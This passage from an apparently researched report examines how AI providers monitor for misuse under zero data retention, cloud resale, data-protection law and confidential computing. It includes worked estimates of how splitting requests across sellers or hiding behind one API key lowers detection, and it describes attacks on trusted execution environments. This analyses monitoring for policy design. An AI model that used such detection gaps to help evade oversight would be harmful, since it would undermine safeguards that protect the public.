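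When a cloud company does keep records, the model's developer often can't see them. AWS doesn't share retained text with developers, who also have no access to the accounts in which Bedrock runs their models. Microsoft makes a similar commitment for the OpenAI models on Azure. For other developers' models that it hosts, Microsoft acts as a data processor, which means it handles data on the customer's behalf, and it doesn't pass prompts to those developers.

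Claude in Microsoft's cloud is an exception. Microsoft sells access to it, but Anthropic runs the model and is the data processor. Anthropic has the same role in Claude Platform on AWS, which is separate from Amazon Bedrock, and in the "Anthropic managed" version of Claude on Google Cloud, which is separate from the "Google managed" version. Two customers could therefore both say they use Claude on AWS while different companies handle their data.

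Under Google's terms for Advanced AI models, both Google and the model's developer use automated tools to analyse the logged data. This could let OpenAI find patterns in how customers use its models on Google Cloud that it couldn't find on Azure, although Google doesn't describe what the developer learns about the customer.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who uses Claude, including customers of cloud companies and the people who use those customers' products, but Anthropic's records cover far fewer of these users. If a group uses Claude directly from Anthropic, through Bedrock and through the Google-managed service, the three companies see what look like three unrelated customers. AWS, unlike Anthropic, could in principle compare the group's use of Claude with its use of other models on Bedrock, but it couldn't see the requests sent to Anthropic or Google.

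Splitting requests among several sellers affects detection much as splitting them among several unlinked accounts does. If the misuser in the worked example divided the 400 requests equally among three sellers, and each seller pooled only its own scores, the chance of at least one alarm would be about 22%, compared with 61% when all the requests were in one place. Many companies use more than one cloud for ordinary business reasons, so detection can weaken in this way even when no one is trying to evade it.

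### Thousands of users behind one key

OpenAI makes customers with ZDR or modified abuse monitoring responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies, and for meeting any legal duties to moderate or report content. AWS makes all Bedrock customers responsible for what their users send and generate.

A company that runs an application under a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement can still keep its own records, may know its users by name, and can ask an employee or subscriber what they were doing. But it sees only the activity in its own application, and it may have nobody who can recognise the early stages of a cyberattack. OpenAI attaches additional requirements to ZDR but doesn't publish them, so it isn't clear whether a customer has to keep its own logs. If the customer also deletes its users' prompts, no one has a record of what those users asked over time.

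The provider may see an application's users as a single stream of requests under one API key. Anthropic requires customers with zero data retention to route web applications through their own servers, because its API rejects requests that come directly from a user's browser. Anthropic would then normally see the server's network address rather than the user's.

Pooling scores across many users can hide a single misuser. Suppose an application has 5,000 users who each send 400 requests, and one of them is the misuser from the earlier worked example. If the provider pools all two million scores, its chance of raising an alarm is about 0.012%, compared with 0.01% for an application with no misuser. About 66 of the 5,000 users would have to behave like the misuser before the provider had an even chance of noticing.

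Safety identifiers, the codes OpenAI recommends for individual users, can undo most of this damage. If every user has a stable code, the provider can keep a separate running score for each, and the chance of catching the misuser returns to 61%. But the provider would also have 5,000 chances of a false alarm instead of one. If the false-alarm rate is one per 10,000 harmless users, it would wrongly suspect at least one person in about 39% of applications this size.

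The benefit depends on the customer sending the same code every time. OpenAI warns that identifiers do not carry over between sessions or between its text, image and voice interfaces, so the software has to send them again in each one. For people who haven't logged in, OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* lets the customer send a session ID instead. A session ID lets OpenAI separate users during a visit, but if it changes on the next visit, the running score resets to zero.

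Customers have a practical reason to send identifiers, because without them OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation if suspicious activity involving the restricted cybersecurity models crosses a threshold. With identifiers, it may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. OpenAI says the process is largely similar for ZDR customers, but a reviewer would presumably have much less to examine if OpenAI had kept no text.

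Blocking one user works only as well as the customer controls its accounts. A blocked person who opens a new account will usually get a new code, so OpenAI asks customers to prevent this. OpenAI can't check for itself that each code belongs to one person.

Identifiers could also link people across applications, depending on how customers create them. If two companies scramble the same email address with the same method, they will produce the same code, and OpenAI could recognise that one person uses both products. If either company adds a secret value of its own before scrambling, the codes won't match. OpenAI doesn't require either approach, and it doesn't disclose whether it compares codes across companies.

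Anthropic's *User Profiles* describes a more detailed system, with records for the people or companies that a customer serves. A real name is optional, and there is a special category for companies to which the customer resells access to Claude. The profiles contain no prompts or responses. ZDR does not cover the profiles, so Anthropic keeps each one until the customer deletes it.

Resale can put several companies between a user and a model. Vercel, for example, runs a gateway that gives software developers access to OpenAI's models and accepts a safety identifier with each request. OpenAI can tell end users apart only if the developer creates a stable identifier for each person and every company in between passes it on.

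## How data-protection law limits retention and the scoring of users

A stable identifier lets OpenAI keep a separate running score for each user, and it also makes that score information about a particular person. In Europe, the score can then fall under *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, including stored prompts that mention someone or that the provider can trace to the person who typed them.

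Hashing a username doesn't necessarily take the resulting code outside the regulation. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that coded data might not be personal data for a recipient that can't realistically identify the people it relates to. OpenAI might be such a recipient if it held only a code and a score. But prompts often contain names, and a provider that uses a code to block one person singles that person out.

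The GDPR contains no general ban on storing prompts for safety, although some customers object that it does. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that financial, healthcare and legal firms could not adopt Anthropic's most capable models because storing proprietary data "violates privacy frameworks and General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requirements". But the regulation sets no maximum period for keeping a log, and it protects a company's proprietary data only where that data is about people. It does require whoever keeps a log to justify it, and in some ways it is stricter about judging people by a score than about storing what they wrote for a month.

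Two records illustrate the difference: a log of every prompt and response, which the provider deletes after 30 days, and a risk score for each account, which triggers a ban once it passes a threshold.

### Who is responsible for the log

The GDPR divides responsibility between controllers and processors. A controller decides why and how to use personal data. Under Article 28, a processor may handle that data only on the controller's documented instructions. When an insurer sends an employee's question to OpenAI, the insurer is normally the controller and OpenAI is the processor.

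OpenAI's *Data processing addendum* (2024) lists "platform abuse, trust and safety monitoring" among the things OpenAI does on the customer's behalf, so anyone who signs it is in effect instructing OpenAI to monitor them for misuse. The addendum also limits storage of API data to 30 days unless the law requires longer.

This is an awkward fit, because the monitoring partly protects OpenAI and the public against the customer. Under Article 28(10), a processor that decides why and how to use data counts as a controller for that use. Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, the controller decides how long to store data. A provider that imposes the same 30-day log on every customer is therefore arguably a controller for that log, whatever the contract says. It would then need its own legal basis for keeping the data and would have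 to tell users about the storage.

The distinction between controllers and processors matters for monitoring across accounts. The monitor that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built groups similar requests regardless of which account sent them. If the accounts belong to different companies, a processor that used it would combine one controller's data with another's. For data covered by California's privacy law, OpenAI's 2024 addendum forbids such combinations except for purposes the law permits. The GDPR has no equivalent clause, but under it either every customer would have to authorise the combination or OpenAI would have to take responsibility for it as a controller.

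### Whether a 30-day log is necessary

Article 5 requires a controller to collect data for specified purposes and not to use it later in ways incompatible with those purposes. A provider that stores prompts to detect misuse could run an improved misuse classifier over them, since the purpose is the same, but couldn't simply pass them to its marketing department.

The same article limits the data to what the purpose requires, and a full log is more open to challenge on this point. A provider can add up weak evidence without keeping any text, and both OpenAI and Anthropic already serve some customers without keeping their text. A regulator could reasonably ask why they need to keep everyone else's prompts. The best answer is probably that investigators need them, since they can't search a score for a name from an outside tip or use it to tell an attacker from a security tester.

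A regulator might also prefer Google's practice of logging only suspicious prompts. That stores much less about innocent people, but it can miss a series of harmless-looking questions. The GDPR doesn't require a provider to choose the less intrusive method if that method doesn't detect misuse adequately. But the provider would need evidence that it doesn't, and the published accounts of real campaigns don't make clear how much stored text contributed to detection.

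Article 5 forbids keeping data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. The Court of Justice applied this rule to a private company in *Digi* (2022). Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, copied customer records into a test database after a server fault and forgot to delete the copy. About a year and a half later, an ethical hacker got into the database, which held data on more than 300,000 people. The Court accepted that testing could be a compatible use of the records, but held that Digi couldn't keep the copy once it had finished the tests and corrected the errors.

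The EU's Court of Justice applied the same rule to credit agencies in December 2023. SCL's *CJEU rules that two data processing practices by credit information agencies* (2023) reports a ruling against SCHUFA, a German credit agency that had copied information from public registers about people released from their debts. The registers deleted these entries after six months, while SCHUFA kept them for three years. The Court held that SCHUFA couldn't keep them for longer than the registers did.

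Thirty days is short by comparison, and a provider can argue that detecting slow campaigns requires at least that much. The worked example only partly supports this, because a 30-day window caught the slow misuser about 10% of the time. Someone could cite that figure in favour of a longer window or as evidence that the log catches too little misuse to justify keeping it. Anthropic's seven-year limit for scores from flagged chats would be harder to defend, unless the company could show that scores that old still help to catch anyone.

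### Finding a legal basis

Every use of personal data also needs one of the six legal grounds in Article 6. For a misuse log, the most natural ground is "legitimate interests". The provider must identify a real interest, show that it needs the data to pursue it, and show that the interests and rights of the people concerned don't outweigh that interest. The GDPR's introductory recitals name fraud prevention and network security as interests that can qualify.

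A general wish to help the police doesn't qualify in the same way. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court held that a private company couldn't in principle rely on an interest in sharing information with law enforcement, because that interest was unrelated to its business. A provider has a stronger case if it describes its purpose as enforcing its own rules and protecting its service. It can also cite the interests of potential victims of an attack, since Article 6 covers the legitimate interests of third parties.

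Sensitive data is a more serious obstacle. Article 9 prohibits the use of data that reveals a person's health, religion, political opinions or sex life, among other things, unless an exception applies, and legitimate interests is not an exception. People type all of this into AI models. In the *Meta* case, the Court held that the prohibition covers a whole set of data if the company collects it together and even one item is sensitive.

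A hospital can usually rely on an exception for medical care, which also covers a provider acting as its processor. A provider that acts as a controller for its own safety log has no such ready-made exception. This may be the best legal argument against logging everything, and it gives providers a reason to insist that they are only processors. If regulators applied the argument literally, it would also cause trouble for any company that stores customers' free text for security, so they may hesitate to do so.

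Article 10 also lets a private company use data about criminal convictions and offences only if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. A note that a named person used the model to break into a hospital's network probably relates to an offence, even if no court has convicted them, but a score of 0.7 for "cyber" is not an accusation of a crime. National laws differ on how much suspicion is enough for the rule to apply. The United Kingdom's version explicitly covers alleged offences, but lets private organisations use the data to prevent or detect unlawful acts under certain conditions. A provider operating across Europe therefore has an incentive to record breaches of its usage policy rather than label people as criminals.

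Some of these rules may change. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October 2026 that member states had agreed a negotiating position on amending the GDPR and related laws (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they rejected a narrower definition of personal data, and that the European Parliament had yet to settle its own position. The privacy group noyb criticises a proposed article on legitimate interests that, in the group's reading, would make almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" lawful (*AI*, 2026).

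If noyb is right, a provider could probably use that article to justify a misuse log, since classifiers are AI systems. noyb is campaigning against the proposal and may be reading it as broadly as possible. On that reading, a provider would still have to comply with the separate rules on automated decisions.

### When a score becomes a decision

The main authority on scoring is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

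Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a score is itself such a decision if someone else "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to deal with the person. Otherwise, a credit agency could avoid the rules by saying that it hadn't decided anything, while a lender using its score couldn't explain a calculation it hadn't made. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

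Like SCHUFA's score, an AI provider's risk score uses statistical patterns to estimate what a person is likely to be doing. Whether Article 22 applies depends on whom the provider bans and how seriously the ban affects them. A company has no rights under the article, so a ban on a whole organisation mostly falls outside it. The article protects an individual subscriber, or an employee whom the provider blocks by safety identifier, if the effect is serious enough.

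A Dutch case about Uber gives some idea of what counts as serious. In 2023, Amsterdam's court of appeal ruled in favour of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after automated fraud checks. The drivers had lost income, and the court thought human involvement in the decisions was little more than symbolic. A freelance programmer who depends on Claude Code for work could make a similar argument, but someone locked out of a chatbot for an afternoon probably couldn't.

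A provider can stay outside Article 22 by having a person make the decision, as OpenAI does before it suspends individual users of its cybersecurity models. But after the SCHUFA judgment, the reviewer has to do more than approve the score. Deleting prompts under ZDR makes it easier to comply with Article 5, but it also removes evidence the reviewer needs to reach an independent judgment, and may leave little besides the score.

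If a ban falls under Article 22, the provider needs one of three exceptions. The first covers decisions necessary for a contract between the provider and the person. It might apply to an individual subscriber, but not to an employee of the insurance company, because the employer holds the contract. The second is explicit consent, which an employee may not be free to refuse. The third is a specific EU or national law authorising the decision. The GDPR's recitals suggest that such laws could cover fraud monitoring and "the security and reliability of a service", so legislators could authorise automated bans for AI misuse.

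Even when an exception applies, the provider must protect the person's rights. If the exception is based on contract or consent, the provider must at least let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that a company must explain clearly how it used someone's data to reach an automated result, although a regulator or court may weigh this against trade secrets. An AI provider could find it difficult to give such an explanation, because full details might help a misuser stay below the threshold.

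The recitals also call for sound statistical methods and for measures to minimise errors. In the worked example with ten misusers among a million harmless accounts, about 94% of the accounts the test flags are harmless, so a provider that banned them all would have trouble defending the result.

The judgment may also affect customers that receive alerts. If a provider tells the insurer that one employee's use looks like preparation for an attack, and the insurer dismisses the employee without investigating further, the provider's role would be much like SCHUFA's and the insurer's much like the lender's. The insurer would avoid most of this problem if it investigated first, using its own copy of the prompts.

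### What carries over from the telecoms cases

The Court of Justice has been much stricter about storage in a series of cases on telephone and internet records. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down an EU directive that required telecoms companies to keep records of everyone's communications for six months to two years. The records showed who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the Court held that member states couldn't impose general retention to fight crime either, though they could require retention for targeted groups or places.

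Germany later required companies to keep location data for only four weeks and other traffic data for ten. In *SpaceNet* (2022), the Court still found this unlawful, because even a few weeks of such records could reveal a great deal about someone's private life. A typical misuse log is also kept for about four weeks and, unlike traffic data, contains what people wrote.

These rulings concern laws that compelled telecoms companies to store data for the authorities to use, and they mostly interpret a separate directive on electronic communications, so they don't directly apply to a log that OpenAI or Anthropic chooses to keep. A private provider keeps its log to protect its own service, and a customer who dislikes this can sometimes buy from another company. The rulings would become much more relevant if a European government ordered AI providers to keep everyone's prompts for the police.

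Some of the reasoning could still influence a regulator weighing legitimate interests. The Court treats storing data about people who are under no suspicion as an intrusion whether or not anyone looks at the data, so a provider can't justify a log merely by saying that staff rarely open it.

However, technical limits on access can help justify retaining data. In its second *La Quadrature du Net* judgment (2024), the Court allowed France to require the general retention of IP addresses to combat online copyright infringement, provided that they were kept strictly separate from other data so that no one could build a detailed picture of a person's life. By analogy, a provider that stored scores separately from text and identities would have a better case than one that stored them together.

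### What the GDPR forbids and what it leaves open

The GDPR allows most of the retention practices a provider would want to use for safety. The table applies to records about identifiable people.

| Practice | Position under the GDPR |
|---|---|
| Keeping all prompts for 30 days to detect misuse | Allowed if the provider can justify it; sensitive data needs a further exception |
| Keeping the log indefinitely in case it proves useful | Forbidden |
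| Keeping a running score after deleting the text | Allowed if justified, possibly for longer than the text |
| Banning someone after a person has examined the evidence | Allowed if justified |
| Banning someone on a score alone | Forbidden if the effect is significant, unless an exception applies |
| Keeping a file on people suspected of crimes | Requires authorisation in EU or national law once it amounts to offence data |

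The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on an AI provider's misuse log, so the first row is a judgment about how the rules would apply. A customer's lawyers may prefer not to rely on that judgment, especially if the customer is a controller that would share the blame. Avoiding storage is simpler than documenting why it is necessary, so asking for ZDR can be sensible even if the law does not ban the log.

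### What health, finance and law add

Customers in some professions have confidentiality duties that go beyond the GDPR. In the United States, the federal health-privacy law HIPAA allows a hospital to share patient information with a contractor that signs a suitable agreement, and doesn't forbid the contractor from storing it. OpenAI lets healthcare customers with such an agreement process patient information under two arrangements in which OpenAI may retain content. But they can use its web-search tool with patient information only in offline mode and only from a project with ZDR.

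German law comes closer to prohibiting retention. Section 203 of the criminal code makes it an offence for doctors, lawyers and certain other professionals to reveal their clients' secrets. Since 2017 they have been able to use outside service providers, but they may disclose only what the provider needs to do its work, and must ensure that the provider keeps it secret. A lawyer can argue that a model needs to read a document to summarise it, but it is harder to argue that the provider needs to keep the document for another month to check for misuse.

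American lawyers have a more flexible duty to make reasonable efforts to protect client information. In a 2024 formal opinion, the American Bar Association advised them to find out how an AI tool stores and uses what they enter, and in some cases to get the client's informed consent. Such rules may allow storage, but the lawyer has to investigate it, and a client can always refuse.

Financial firms are often concerned about who can read their data. EU market-abuse rules forbid people from disclosing inside information outside the normal course of their work. A bank that uses a model to prepare a takeover may not want the provider's reviewers to see the target's name, even if they are bound to keep it confidential. Financial firms must also keep records. American brokers, for example, must keep business communications for at least three years. A firm with zero data retention may therefore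 have to store its own copy of some exchanges that its provider deletes.

These duties generally bind the customer, which remains responsible if the provider leaks or misuses the information. A contract can be stricter than any of them. If a consultant has promised a client that no outside company will keep a copy of the client's documents, the consultant breaks that promise by sending them to a provider that keeps logs for 30 days, even if every relevant law allows it.

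According to Willing, Anthropic spoke to more than 100 business customers and found that many, especially in regulated industries, "found it difficult to use models with data retention". This account of the complaints is milder than the claim that storage is illegal. The difficulty could mean a legal ban, a burdensome approval process or a promise to clients, so the account doesn't show how many customers would have broken a law by accepting storage.

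### Laws that require records

The EU's AI Act, however, which regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, requires companies to retain some data. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, the companies that supply and use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise.

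These duties don't yet apply. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The amendment did not change the six-month period.

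Even then, the Act won't require OpenAI or Anthropic to keep a general misuse log. It is meant to address faults in risky systems more than misuse by their users. Logs must record events that help identify risks and monitor how the system works, but the Act doesn't specify that every log must contain full prompts and responses.

If the insurance company built a tool on a commercial model to set life insurance prices, which the Act classes as high-risk, it would probably be responsible for the tool's logs. It could keep them on its own servers for six months while the model's provider kept nothing. The Act would then produce a longer record than most providers keep, but the insurer would hold that record and would see only its own traffic.

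The Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and to document and report serious incidents. A developer might argue that it needs stored prompts to do this. These duties would help it justify a log under the GDPR, but they set no retention period and let the developer choose how to meet them. American duties to report child sexual abuse material give companies a narrower reason to keep particular content.

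### Storage by region

OpenAI's terms for regional storage reduce monitoring, since customers in most regions outside the United States must give up the ordinary abuse-monitoring log and sign an amendment on retention.

No general rule of European law requires regional storage. The GDPR allows companies to send personal data abroad under certain safeguards, such as standard contracts approved by the European Commission, and OpenAI's 2024 addendum provides for these. Customers may still choose regional storage because a regulator or client prefers it, or because they distrust foreign courts. Under OpenAI's terms, that choice also determines whether anyone can review past requests for misuse.

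OpenAI doesn't explain the condition. One plausible reason is that its ordinary logs and the staff who investigate them are in the United States, so to log the text it would have to build a separate monitoring system for each region, which would cost more than leaving the text out.

The two additional arrangements that OpenAI accepts in Europe preserve some monitoring. In one, it keeps content in encrypted logs that its staff review only if the law requires it. In the other, it may keep and review content that its classifiers flag.

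Regional storage may not stop a provider from keeping a running score for each account. OpenAI allows itself to store system data, including metadata without customer content, outside the region the customer chose. It doesn't say whether system data includes classifier scores. If so, OpenAI could still compare accounts around the world after it stops keeping the text.

### The New York Times preservation order

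The New York Times' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI provides the strongest evidence for the privacy case against storage. News organisations wanted OpenAI's logs to check whether ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order the company to preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that many privacy laws gave users the right to have their data deleted.

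By May, the company still hadn't said whether it would preserve those chats without an order. On 13 May, Magistrate Judge Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered it to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a privacy law might require deletion. The court refused a few days later to reconsider or narrow the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

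For ordinary API customers, this removed the 30-day limit on how long logs were kept. It did not affect ZDR customers, so a business that had requested ZDR as a precaution could reasonably conclude that the precaution was justified.

The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the company's duty to keep new data that September. OpenAI still had to hold most of what it had already preserved, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to continue preserving output from accounts linked to almost 90 web domains, wherever their users were. OpenAI says that the remaining material is limited user data from April to September 2025 and that only a small legal and security team can access it.

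The court also ordered OpenAI to hand over chats, which is more intrusive than preserving them. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order to produce 20 million chats and rejected OpenAI's privacy objections. Identifying details were to be removed from the chats. In March 2026, Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

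The case shows that a provider can't guarantee its own deletion period. It is weaker evidence that a 30-day safety log is dangerous in itself, because the 20 million chats came from consumer histories going back to 2022. A provider that deleted everything after 30 days would have had far less to hand over when the lawsuit began. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, similarly argues in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company concerned about privacy wouldn't have collected so much.

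Deleting data carries its own legal risk once a lawsuit has begun. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the news organisations suing OpenAI asked the court to penalise it, partly for allegedly deleting chat logs. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that in early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which could decide all or part of the case without a trial.

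Users have also objected to how stored chats are handled when no court order is involved. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action from September 2026, in which two ChatGPT users allege that outside companies reviewed millions of conversations without consent. These are only allegations, and they concern a consumer product, but they suggest that some people mind human review at least as much as storage.

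ZDR may not protect customers from every future court order to retain data. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a federal court in California ordered a file-sharing website to start saving its visitors' internet addresses, which the site had chosen not to log. The court treated the addresses as existing records because they passed through the server's working memory. The judge stressed the particular facts of the case, and nobody appears to have obtained such an order against an AI provider's ZDR service. But prompts also pass through a provider's memory in readable form, even if the provider deletes them moments later.

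## Encrypted processing and self-hosted models

A provider's machines normally hold prompts in readable form while processing them. Confidential computing instead processes them inside hardware designed to keep even the machine's operator from reading them. A customer can also avoid the provider by self-hosting a model on hardware or cloud accounts the customer controls.

Both approaches can leave the provider without a log of what people ask. They differ a great deal in how much monitoring can survive.

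### How a request reaches a protected machine

WhatsApp's Private Processing lets an AI model summarise messages or suggest replies without showing the messages to Meta, which owns WhatsApp. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which the company last updated in October 2026, describes the process in detail. In outline, it works like this:

1. The phone gets an anonymous credential, which proves that it is running genuine WhatsApp without revealing whose phone it is. It contacts Meta through another company's relay, which hides its network address while Meta's systems choose a machine.
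2. The machine replies with a remote attestation, a cryptographic proof of which software it is running. Its processor took a fingerprint of that software at start-up. The processor signs the fingerprint, together with a new encryption key and a random number from the phone, using a secret unique to the chip.
3. The phone checks that AMD made the chip, that the random number is the one it sent, and that the software appears in a log kept by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. If a check fails, the phone sends no messages.
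4. The phone encrypts the request so that only the protected machine can open it. Meta's other servers pass along data they can't read.
5. The model runs inside the protected machine. The processor encrypts the machine's main memory and blocks access by the software that manages the server.
6. The machine encrypts the answer and sends it back. It doesn't keep the messages, and the session's keys are temporary.

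Because the machine remembers nothing, the phone has to send the earlier conversation again with every request.

Google's Private AI Compute, which gives phones access to larger models, handles the third step differently. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025), an audit for Google by the security firm NCC Group, explains that the phone doesn't check the attestation itself. Instead, it trusts a key built into its software, and Google's internal systems let a server use the matching private key only after checking the server's attestation. The auditors think this protects users well against a rogue administrator. But they conclude that Google "as a whole organization" could still extract the data, and that no company that designs its own AI chips can avoid having this power.

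Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute on its own chips in 2024. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* requires that only the user can see the data, even during processing, and that no copy remains in logs afterwards. In 2026 Apple extended the service to Google Cloud, using Intel processors and NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of a model's calculations. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, it still controls the software there. The attestation relies on at least two independent vendors wherever a compromised component could leak data, so a flaw in one vendor's product shouldn't be enough to defeat it.

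### What outsiders can check

An attestation shows that a machine is running software with a particular fingerprint, but somebody still has to examine the software to find out what it does.

Apple gives outsiders the most to inspect. In 2024 it promised to publish the software of every production build, and said that users' devices would send data only to servers running published software. Willison (2024), a software developer who follows AI closely, thought this was the most impressive part of the design. Apple has also promised to publish the software for the Google Cloud version. It plans to give researchers access to live machines, and it keeps a ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware the system uses. Apple was still phasing in some of these protections during a preview in the summer of 2026.

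Meta releases its programs to eligible researchers but keeps its models and their standing instructions private. A researcher could therefore confirm that a misuse classifier runs and trace where its results go, but would find it harder to judge how well it works. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) reports that Secorizon, a security firm, examined 40 sections of the log of approved software in May and found that 30 were still in their initial state and that Meta had never set up the other ten. This raises doubts about whether outsiders could verify the system at the time, though it doesn't show that Meta could read anyone's messages.

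Google disclosed less at first. When the audit appeared in November 2025, the company was publishing fingerprints of its server programs and planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence later. An outsider can tell from a fingerprint alone that a program has changed, but not what the program does.

### Misuse checks inside the machine

Single-request screening works inside a protected machine much as it does elsewhere. Google's AI Safety Modules run in protected hardware and check each response against Google's policies. NCC Group (2025) also audited WhatsApp's message summaries, including a set of "Output Guard" models. Meta's software log includes an entry for the thresholds of its "integrity checks".

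These checks matter more now that people can use Private Processing for open-ended conversation. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* announced Incognito Chat, which saves nothing. Meta says it can't read the chats. According to eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private*, the chatbot will refuse harmful or illegal requests and initially handles only text. The article also quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, who worried that nobody would be accountable for the chatbot's answers.

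Effective checks for misuse need not slow the model much. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. With both set to flag at most 5% of harmless transcripts, the classifier caught 93.1% of harmful passages in transcripts of AI agents, while a separate language model that read the text caught 72.7%. Running the classifier on one extra GPU reduced the main model's output by 0.6%. A 5% false-alarm rate is too high for automatic bans, but a provider could use such a classifier to decide which exchanges need a closer look.

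In Private Processing, however, Meta doesn't learn what its classifiers find. The system also hides the size of the traffic between the classifiers and its other parts, because that size could reveal a result. If the chatbot refuses to help with an attack, only the user sees the refusal.

Meta does allow some information out of the machine:

- log messages that match an approved list of patterns
- error reports with sensitive details removed
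- numerical counters, such as processor use

The rules for filtering log messages are part of the attested software, so a researcher can check them. Meta could in principle count how many requests the machine refused, which would let it see a general rise in misuse without knowing who was responsible. Meta doesn't say that it keeps such a count, and doing so would fit poorly with its efforts to hide classifier results.

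Web searches are the main exception for content. If a prompt requires current information, the model can send Meta up to five readable search queries, each no longer than 100 characters. Meta passes them to a search engine without linking them to the user. Users can see the queries or turn searching off.

This design limits misuse detection more than ZDR does because it also rules out a running score. Private Processing uses anonymous credentials and treats every request independently, so there is no account to attach scores to. For some features, the phone later connects directly to the machine. This may reveal the phone's network address to Meta, but it doesn't reveal what the user asked or how a classifier scored it. The misuser in the earlier example would face only single-request screening.

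A protected machine doesn't have to discard all user data between requests. It could save an encrypted running score for each account, allow only approved software to open it, and send an alert once the score passed a threshold. It would also need to detect when someone had replaced the saved score with an older, lower one. Apple, Google and Meta instead chose to keep no user data between requests, which is simpler to explain and to verify.

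Tetali, who leads a team at OpenAI that builds privacy infrastructure, argues more generally in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and attestation can support strong safeguards without routine human access to data. He lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Appeals look especially hard to me, because it is difficult to show that a ban was wrong if nobody can open the records behind it.

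### Weaknesses in the protection

The protection depends on many details outside the chip. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the firm's audit of WhatsApp's system before launch. (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is another name for a protected machine.) The audit found 28 problems, eight of them serious. In one case, the machine loaded some settings after the processor had taken the machine's fingerprint, so a malicious insider at Meta could have changed the software's behaviour without changing the attestation. Meta fully fixed 16 of the problems, partly fixed four, and explained why it left the other eight, which were all minor.

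The most notable findings in the Google audit were low risk. For example, differences in timing might identify a user under particular conditions. But the auditors didn't examine the AMD-based platform that part of the system runs on, and in 2026 researchers found serious flaws in that kind of hardware.

In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues showed in *DDRop* that someone with brief physical access to a server could undermine both Intel's and AMD's protection, using a device whose parts cost $159. On Intel machines, they could also forge an attestation. They point out that data-centre staff, suppliers or law enforcement might be able to get such access.

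Two more attacks on AMD processors became public in November, and neither needs physical tampering. *Mior* (2026) describes one that can read and change protected memory and forge attestations. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the attacker must already control the server's management software and firmware, but could then read and write protected memory in all 1,000 attempts. The other attack, *SKYFALL*, recovers data that a protected machine leaves behind in the processor. AMD planned to send server makers the relevant firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December.

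Another problem affects the connection rather than the chip. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers could redirect a user's data to a compromised machine after the user's device had verified a genuine one. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected systems including WhatsApp's Private Processing.

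These attacks mostly threaten users' privacy. They wouldn't help a WhatsApp user hide misuse, because the attacker has to control the server or the network. They become a problem for monitoring when the customer owns the server, as with some self-hosted models.

### What encryption costs in speed

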